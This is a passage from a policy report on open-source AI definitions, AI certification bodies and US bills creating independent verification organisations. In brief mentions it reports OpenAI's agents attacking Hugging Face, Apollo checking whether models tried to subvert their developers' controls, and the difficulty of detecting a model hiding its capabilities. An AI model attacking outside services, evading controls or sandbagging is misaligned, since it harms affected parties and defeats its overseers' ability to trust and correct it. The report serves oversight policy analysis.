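Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* attributes a "special status" to OSI among the groups trying to define open AI, because OSI maintains the definition of open-source software and many AI developers consider themselves open-source developers. So far this status hasn't brought agreement. OpenUK reports that the AI definition "did not gain support" and that measuring each part separately is probably the better approach. OpenUK helped Meta launch Llama 2, so it may be somewhat sympathetic to looser standards, though it states that Llama 2 was never open source.

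Much of the disagreement is about training data. By the Open Source Initiative's own summary, those who want developers to release all of it argue that anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. If developers only describe the data, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the description is incomplete or wrong. They also can't check whether the data included a test's questions, which would make the model's scores on that test unreliable.

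OSI's answer is partly that the law can prevent developers from publishing their training data. A hospital, for example, may train a model on patient records that it cannot publish. Copyright law causes the same problem on a larger scale. All Things Open points out that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining allow developers to train on copyrighted works but not to redistribute them. If open-source AI required full release of the data, OSI argues, it would be limited to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed developers could use everything else.

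OSI also argues that training data is not the equivalent of source code. Programmers change a program by editing its source code, but people who modify a trained model usually start from its weights. The volunteers who helped OSI write the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a system than the data.

This second argument is convincing for modifying a model but much less so for studying one, which is also one of OSI's four freedoms. OSI concedes that openly shared data is the best way for users to study a system. A description of the data would probably be enough for a housing agency that wants to adapt a model and avoid depending on one supplier. If the agency wants to know why the model gives bad advice to tenants in one district, it may need the data itself.

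OSI is also somewhat unclear about what training data developers must provide. Its FAQ requires all the training data that can legally be shared, but the definition itself requires only a list of the public data and where to find it. The difference matters because links stop working, and a certifier would have to decide whether a list of dead links is good enough.

Even if everyone accepted the definition, OSI's old method would not work as well. A licence is a fixed text that thousands of projects can share, but each model has its own data, and someone has to judge whether the description of that data would let a skilled person build an equivalent. OSI will keep reviewing legal documents but has ruled out reviewing individual AI systems, and it stresses that the results for OLMo and the others "are not certifications of any kind".

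### Who checks the claims?

White and colleagues explain that, under the Linux Foundation's scheme, developers classify their own models rather than having the foundation certify them. A developer enters a model's parts and licences in a web form, the Model Openness Tool, and receives a badge to display. Anyone who thinks the badge is wrong can file a dispute, and the main penalty for a false claim is a damaged reputation. OSI and the Linux Foundation are both scheme owners, but neither scheme has an independent certifier.

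False claims of openness are common enough to have a name, "openwashing", which Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Models* describes as releasing one component of a model and claiming that the whole model is open source. White and colleagues think some of the mislabelling comes from confusion, since developers often use licences written for code, which don't suit weights or data. They also report that people fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and publish the result under a permissive one without the right to do so. A buyer who trusts the label could then unknowingly breach the original licence. A certifier would have to read a model's stated licence and also trace the models it was derived from.

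The certifier would also have to check that the published data is the data the developer used. A developer might leave out a collection of pirated books, for example. With a Class I release, the certifier could start from one checkpoint, run the published code on the published data, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. This would require repeating only part of the training. The match wouldn't be exact, because training is hard to replicate, but a large omission might show. If the developer has released only a description of the data, the certifier would need confidential access to the data itself, which is the same kind of inside access a safety auditor needs.

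### The EU's exemption for open models

Laws that treat open models more leniently give developers a stronger reason to exaggerate how open their models are. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about its architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that limit use to research or, like Llama 2's, set a threshold for the number of users.

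Developers can qualify for the exemption without releasing their training data or training code. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training content, as other developers of general-purpose models do. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, so a model as capable as K3 may well not qualify. A separate exemption for AI systems, as opposed to models, doesn't cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots.

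In the United States, openness can also affect safety checks. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) relays a report that the White House planned in August to review only closed models for security risks, at least for now.

### Open models in GSA's contract clause

GSA's proposed clause for large language models makes openness a direct part of purchasing terms. The March 2026 draft met strong opposition, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June draft as a substantial revision. The June version would let contractors use "incidental" foreign components, including open-source ones, if these met the clause's limits on foreign control.

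The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, replied that this still amounted to a ban on open source. Developers routinely fine-tune one model to make another, or train a small model to imitate a large one, and their documentation often doesn't mention the original model. A contractor might have to do forensic work on the weights to find out where a model came from, and still not get an answer.

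The August objections that Will reports were mostly about flow-down, the passing of contract terms to suppliers. Nvidia pointed out that someone who publishes a model may have no dealings with the government and never see its data. A contractor could not get such a publisher to accept GSA's terms, so the clause would exclude the model. Palantir, which offers other developers' models on its platform, objected that it would have to answer for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called the flow-down to open-weight developers unworkable.

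The final clause largely removes Nvidia's problem, because its terms now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A publisher handles no government data when a contractor downloads its model and runs it on the contractor's own servers.

GSA kept more of the foreign-control rules. Contractors don't have to pass these down for a "Fully Open Model" or an "Open-LLM Component", but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. If a subcontractor runs a government chatbot on a foreign model, the clause seems to require the main contractor to pass on the foreign-control terms when the developer published only the weights, but not when it also published the code and data. So foreign open-weight models such as K3 are the most likely to have trouble with these rules.

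GSA's idea of full openness differs from the others:

| Part | OSI definition | Model Openness Framework | EU exemption for models | GSA "Fully Open Model" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Class III | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Yes | Class II | No | Yes |
| Data-processing code | Yes | Class I | No | Yes |
| Description of the data | Yes, detailed | Class III, a data card | A summary, as for other models | No |
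| Training datasets | No, if described | Class I | No | Yes |
| Open licence | Yes | Yes, except for datasets | Yes | No |

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the parts of a Fully Open Model must be "publicly available for inspection", with no mention of a licence. A developer could therefore publish every part, forbid anyone to change them, and still qualify. A hospital's model trained on private patient data could meet OSI's definition if the hospital described the data carefully, but GSA would not count it as fully open because the data is not public.

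The hospital's model might instead count as an Open-LLM Component, which GSA defines as openly licensed software available in source-code form. GSA refers to a NIST security standard, rather than to OSI, for the meaning of open source. A file of weights may not be in source-code form, however permissive its licence, and GSA's separate definition of open-weight models suggests that GSA doesn't think it is. An independent certificate could help contractors show which category a model belongs to, but GSA would first have to decide whether to accept it.

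The companies that objected in August have said little about the result. Nvidia and Palantir did not respond to a request for their reactions, and Microsoft declined to comment (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements but thought several provisions could still keep technology companies out of the public market. In December the Business Software Alliance was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

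## Who could found an AI certifier without a government mandate?

A certifier without a government mandate needs to win over developers and buyers at the same time. Developers will pay for a certificate if buyers value it, but buyers have little use for one that hardly any developer holds.

Suppose an assessment costs a developer $200,000 a year, and the developer bids for 20 contracts a year, each worth $500,000 in profit. The certificate raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but only with buyers who care about it. If a share s of buyers care, the certificate earns 20 × s × 0.1 × $500,000, or $1 million × s, so the developer breaks even when a fifth of buyers care. But a purchasing officer who wants at least three competing bids can't require a certificate that only one developer holds. Developers and buyers can therefore wait for each other indefinitely, even if they would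 all be better off with the certificate in general use.

Several kinds of organization can start a certifier before buyers ask for certificates. Non-profit evaluators can rely on donors until buyers are interested. Insurers attach cover to the certificate, so even the first holder benefits. Established certifiers sell to their existing customers, and industry consortia try to recruit developers and buyers together.

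### Non-profit evaluators

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has gained the most access to developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Lack of money doesn't seem to be limiting METR, whose *Updates* page records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026.

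Developers had reasons other than sales to let evaluators in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar commitment. It writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

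Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, is the more generous of the two. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

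OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a company rather than a non-profit, and Apollo has a monitoring product of its own. Their terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor and host | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors | Its own assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can redact preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
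| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's redaction of confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | A report on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |
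| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, and relays a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth over $5 billion.

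Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale researchers think the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

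Still, the terms have improved quickly. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Five months later, OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. But OpenAI kept some control over timing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but an agency could sign a contract in the meantime without knowing about the problem.

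### Why their reports are not certificates

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic would be of little use to a purchasing officer. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This matters a lot to anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development, but METR had no standard for maximum speed that Anthropic could pass or fail.

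Some of the work at OpenAI is closer to certification. Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A claim like this could be certified if there were a written definition of "subvert", a minimum amount of evidence and a rule for when the finding lapses. The current agreements cover pilots, and none creates a certificate that a developer could lose.

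METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, not just information in the preset categories it described in October. The difference may be due to timing, since the assessment had begun in August.

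A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the full version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, December 4, in a document of the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

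Ordinary certifiers keep their evidence confidential too. Schellman did not publish its working papers when it certified Anthropic's management system under ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can accept this partly because an accreditor checks how Schellman works and can look at its files. METR has no accreditor, so readers have to trust that its unpublished evidence supports its conclusions, relying on the word of METR or of Anthropic, which says it broadly agrees.

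Observers disagree about how far to trust METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR's people are too close to those they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some such employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

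The complaint about staffing seems the weakest of these. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, answering four such questions a year at each of five developers would take 550 person-weeks, or roughly a dozen full-time people. METR's donors could probably pay for that. Finding a dozen people with the right skills and no close ties to the industry would be harder, and getting five developers to admit them every year would be harder still. The objection about revocable authority is the serious one. Donor money can't fix it, but a buyer could by refusing to deal with developers who end the access.

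### AVERI and the plan to accredit auditors

Brundage and colleagues want the organisations that already evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. The programme would have tiers and specialist endorsements, so a group might be qualified to audit a developer's information security but not its alignment tests. Accredited auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

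The evaluators could start such a programme without waiting for a law, unlike the government-backed "auditor of auditors" that the same paper proposes. They have already begun to write rules for themselves. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. A buyer could refer to a standard like this in a tender, although it covers only the evaluator's working conditions and not the model.

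Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 to promote this kind of auditing. AVERI studies and argues for audits but does not sell them, so it is not a candidate certifier. This should help if it ever takes part in judging auditors. But the field is small, and the paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce, the insurance start-up AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could end up seeking accreditation. AIUC is also one of AVERI's funders. Experts in a new field often have to write its first rules, but buyers would have good reason to want some outsiders on any accreditation board.

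### A standard that comes with insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former METR executive. It owns AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It also offers insurance against the losses those agents cause.

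AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An auditor checks the company's policies and controls, and testers try to make its AI agent leak data, invent facts, give harmful answers or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter, and AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. The certificate applies mainly to the system, so it doesn't cover the frontier model underneath.

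Schellman was the first firm AIUC approved to audit against the standard. Certified companies include UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and announced in February 2026 that it had obtained insurance for its agents based on the certificate.

Insurance eases the start-up problem because the first certified company benefits even if no other company joins. The size of the benefit depends on the insurance market. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each year of making a mistake that costs $5 million, for an expected annual loss of $100,000. If the standard's controls halve that chance, the insurer saves an average of $50,000 a year and can't afford to lower the premium by more than that. A company that pays $80,000 for the audit and tests would lose money if the discount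 were its only benefit.

A certificate is worth more to the company if insurers won't cover it without one and its customers insist on cover. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. The more widely insurers exclude AI, the more valuable a certificate that qualifies a company for cover becomes. The same paper recommends that public buyers require frontier developers to carry explicit cover for AI risks, which would greatly help a firm like AIUC. AIUC staff contributed to the paper.

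An insurer also has a reason to be strict that other certifiers lack, because it pays when a certified agent fails, but this incentive is limited. A policy has a maximum payout, so a disaster ten times that size costs the insurer no more than one that just reaches it. If AIUC arranges the policy and another company carries the risk, AIUC loses less from a bad certificate. Premiums also reflect only losses that someone can claim for, such as a leaked customer database. A chatbot that quietly discourages eligible tenants from applying for help may never lead to a claim.

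### Established certifiers

A company like Schellman would have little trouble getting started. It already audits software companies for SOC 2 and other security standards, so it can offer an AI certificate to clients it visits every year and reuse some of the evidence. It also didn't have to invent a standard, because it certifies against ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. If one fails to catch on, Schellman can keep selling certification against the other.

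Some product-testing companies are also moving into AI certification. UL Solutions, whose predecessor made its name testing electrical appliances, now assesses AI built into products. In Germany, several of the TÜV companies, which inspect cars, lifts and much else, set up a joint venture called TÜV AI.Lab to work out how to test AI against the EU's AI Act. They started before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems applied because they expected the law to bring them customers. A start-up would struggle to finance itself while waiting for those customers.

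Established certification firms have procedures for handling complaints, rotating auditors and withdrawing certificates, and purchasing officers know their names. It is less clear that they can detect when a frontier model is hiding its capabilities. They can hire people with that skill, but they have to compete for them with developers and with groups like METR. This may be why established firms have done best at certifying management systems and finished products, where their existing skills apply.

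Consultancies are also entering the field, and they bring conflicts of interest. In October, Anthropic named Accenture as one of its evaluators, in an announcement that also said evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally. Accenture has a business group devoted to selling and installing Anthropic's models for clients. Because Accenture is so large, this group may bring in only a small part of its income, so Accenture could meet the criterion as written. But a government choosing between Claude and a rival would be unwise to treat Accenture as a disinterested judge.

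### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) tried to recruit buyers and developers of medical AI at once. Its founders included Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford, whose hospitals buy medical AI, and they were joined by Microsoft and Google, which make it. Any test the members agreed on would have had users from the start.

In a December 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, people connected with the coalition proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". The laboratories would test tools on data from many kinds of patients and publish the results. A hospital's patients may differ from those in the developer's data, so a tool that works well in Minnesota may miss more cases in Mississippi. CHAI planned to certify the laboratories, and in 2024 it released draft rules for doing so. It also drafted a model card for medical AI tools.

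The plan had close ties to government, though no law required anyone to use the laboratories. Two senior health officials, one from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and one from the federal office for health IT, helped write the *JAMA* article. Both had non-voting seats on CHAI's board, which they gave up in 2024.

That year, Republican members of Congress wrote to the FDA with objections. Large hospital systems and technology companies develop AI tools themselves, and under the plan they might have run the laboratories that tested, for a fee, their smaller competitors' tools. After the change of administration, the opposition came from the health department. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then its deputy secretary, publicly disowned the coalition and accused it of trying to form a cartel.

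CHAI moved away from certifying a national network of laboratories. It kept the model card and began connecting developers and hospitals with outside testing companies. In 2025 it partnered with the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. That September they published guidance on the responsible use of AI, with a voluntary certification planned to follow. It would assess how a hospital chooses and monitors its AI tools, so a developer wouldn't need to submit a model to a competitor's laboratory.

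The critics' concern about conflicts of interest was reasonable, and CHAI could have partly addressed it by barring laboratories from testing products that compete with their owners'. It is hard to tell whether that would have been enough, because critics also objected to any private body acting like a regulator with officials' approval. CHAI had relied on its standing with one administration, and the next one held that standing against it. The model card did better, probably because adopting it required less of everyone. A developer can fill it in without paying a laboratory, and a hospital can use it even if no other hospital does.

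### How the four compare

| Founder | Expertise | Independence | Funding | Closeness to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | Strongest on frontier models | Often take no fees from developers, but need their permission and have social ties to them | Mostly donors | Distant; they write mainly for the public, developers and policymakers |
| Insurers | Good on agents and insurable losses; use outside auditors | Earn money from certified companies, but may lose it when certified agents fail | Investors, fees and premiums | Close to companies that buy agents |
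| Established certifiers | Strong on audits and product tests, less proven on frontier models | Formal rules and accreditors, but the client pays | Clients' fees | Close; purchasing officers already use their certificates |
| Industry consortia | Strong on the conditions of use | Members may judge competitors | Members and partners | Closest, since buyers are members |

Purchasing officers get the least usable paperwork from the evaluators who know frontier models best, and the firms with the most useful paperwork have mostly assessed other things. AIUC-1 addresses part of this problem by having one company write the standard and another audit against it. A similar division could work for frontier models. METR or Apollo could examine the model, an established certifier could turn the findings into a certificate with a scope and an expiry date, and an accreditor could inspect both organizations'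 confidential evidence.

This arrangement would still depend on developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI granted access when they were under heavy public pressure, and they might offer worse terms once that pressure fades. A founder who wants the access to last would need to find a few large buyers early, even if that means starting with a narrower certificate, such as one confirming that the developer reported its safety tests honestly.

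## What powers do new US laws and bills give to independent verifiers?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit the evaluators now working inside them. A law could require developers to admit a verifier, or reward those that do so voluntarily. US lawmakers have tried both approaches. They usually call the verifier an independent verification organisation (IVO).

### The theory behind IVOs

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety standards, and AI developers would have to pay these regulators to oversee them (AI Frontiers, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). The policy writer Dean Ball likens his version, "private governance", to the supervision of banks. Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

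Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, and licensed IVOs compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Developers opt in "to earn a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it". For example, a state might decide that a model must not give an untrained person useful help with making a nerve agent. Each IVO would work out how to test for this and update its tests as models change. Supporters argue that legislators couldn't write such tests because they understand the systems less well than developers do, and that tests written into a statute would soon be out of date.

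The weak point is the government's ability to tell a good independent verification organization (IVO) from a lax one. Nerve-agent attacks are so rare that ten years could pass without one under either IVO. The government would then have to judge the IVOs by their methods, which is much of the work it had hoped to delegate.

Developers can decline oversight under Fathom's version, whereas Hadfield's requires them to buy it. Fathom's version therefore needs a reward big enough to attract developers, and in California that reward was supposed to be protection in court.

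### How California's SB 813 changed

According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications and to withdraw certificates. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

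Suppose a developer expects one $10 million claim a year and has a 30 percent chance of losing it, so its expected cost is $3 million. If the presumption halves that chance, the developer saves $1.5 million a year, more than enough to cover a $500,000 assessment. If the certificate is only one more piece of evidence and cuts the chance to 27 percent, the developer saves only $300,000 and would do better to skip the assessment.

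Lawmakers dropped the presumption when they rewrote the bill around a new state commission that would designate IVOs. In August 2026 they dropped the commission too. The remaining bill passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 53–4, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. AI Frontiers counts the bill as a failure, but it was the liability shield that failed.

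The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. The deadline applies only to the rules, so the first designations may come later. An applicant will have to show its qualifications and propose its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons such as misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

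Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The agency must post a prominent statement that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system or model. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording refers only to whether an audit took place, not to whether the developer passed, so judges will have to decide how much a bad result counts.

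A California IVO therefore gets a state designation that it can show to potential clients, but no right to see a developer's models and no power to delay a release.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state has designated for its expertise in assessing risk, so IVOs appear to be a subset of the auditors the registry covers.

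### Who would have to hire an IVO under the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would give IVOs much more power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties grow with their size:

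| Class of developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None required |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment by an IVO of whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough |

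The yearly auditor needs relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer but, unlike the independent verification organization (IVO), doesn't need a licence. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework is strong enough, since a company can fully comply with a weak one.

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would issue the licences. Applicants would submit a plan covering their tests, staff, any subcontractors, and how they would keep their methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

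The plan has to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 10 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to say which IVO is right. The under secretary could reduce such disagreements by approving only certain methods, but the government would then be setting some of the standards that IVOs are supposed to set under the theory.

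### From the first report to an emergency order

The developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access. The assessment would also cover the developer's internal use of its models, which can begin long before public release.

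At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether it thought that was enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had opted in, could challenge redactions that seemed too broad. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation in June 2026.

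If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The bill itself doesn't require a developer to make the fixes its IVO recommends, although the under secretary's regulations could. But a developer that failed to respond, or misled the government in its response, would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO itself couldn't stop the model, but the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting it for up to 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days, which the Secretary could renew on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

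### Immunity and the loss of a licence

If a model caused a catastrophe, people could not normally sue the licensed IVO that had assessed it. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and the plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. SB 813 would originally have given legal protection to the developer instead.

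It's hard to see who would take the job without some protection from liability. An evaluator with a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few insurers would offer to cover it. But this protection also means that an IVO has much less to fear from a careless assessment than an insurer does, since it might lose only its licence.

The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO departed materially from it, if its methods became obsolete, or if it lost its independence. The under secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

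This defence seems sensible, but it gives the IVO a reason to report every problem it can think of. A report with 200 warnings protects the IVO better than one with only the five that matter, but a purchasing officer would find it much harder to use.

### Would the threshold catch the right models?

The bill is based on the assumption that dangerous models need a lot of computing to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) casts doubt on this. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high.

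*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Developers have since released far more capable models.

The bill could still apply to Anthropic, because a single model above the computing threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and if only "most" of Anthropic's models were below it, some were probably above it. The bill also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could push other models over the threshold. But the duties largely apply to individual models. A developer's safety framework must cover each of its *frontier* models, and the IVO assesses the risks of those models. If a developer's strongest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the IVO would have no clear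 authority over that model.

The gap would probably grow. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. The under secretary would have to review the threshold every two years and account for such gains, but could only raise it.

The EU's rule is more flexible. CSIS notes that the EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if the model is below the EU's lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act could copy this, but someone would then have to decide which small models are dangerous. A purely numerical substitute is hard to find. Pretraining loss, which Kaplan discusses, measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, but doesn't reflect what the model learns from later reinforcement learning.

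### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act has not got far. Its latest listed step is a referral to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the session ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

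Even if the bill passed quickly, the first IVOs would not be licensed soon. The duty to hire one begins a year after the under secretary first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. If the President signed the bill at the end of 2026, the licensing rules would be due in mid-2027. If the first licence then took another six months, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO.

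### Other states' laws and bills

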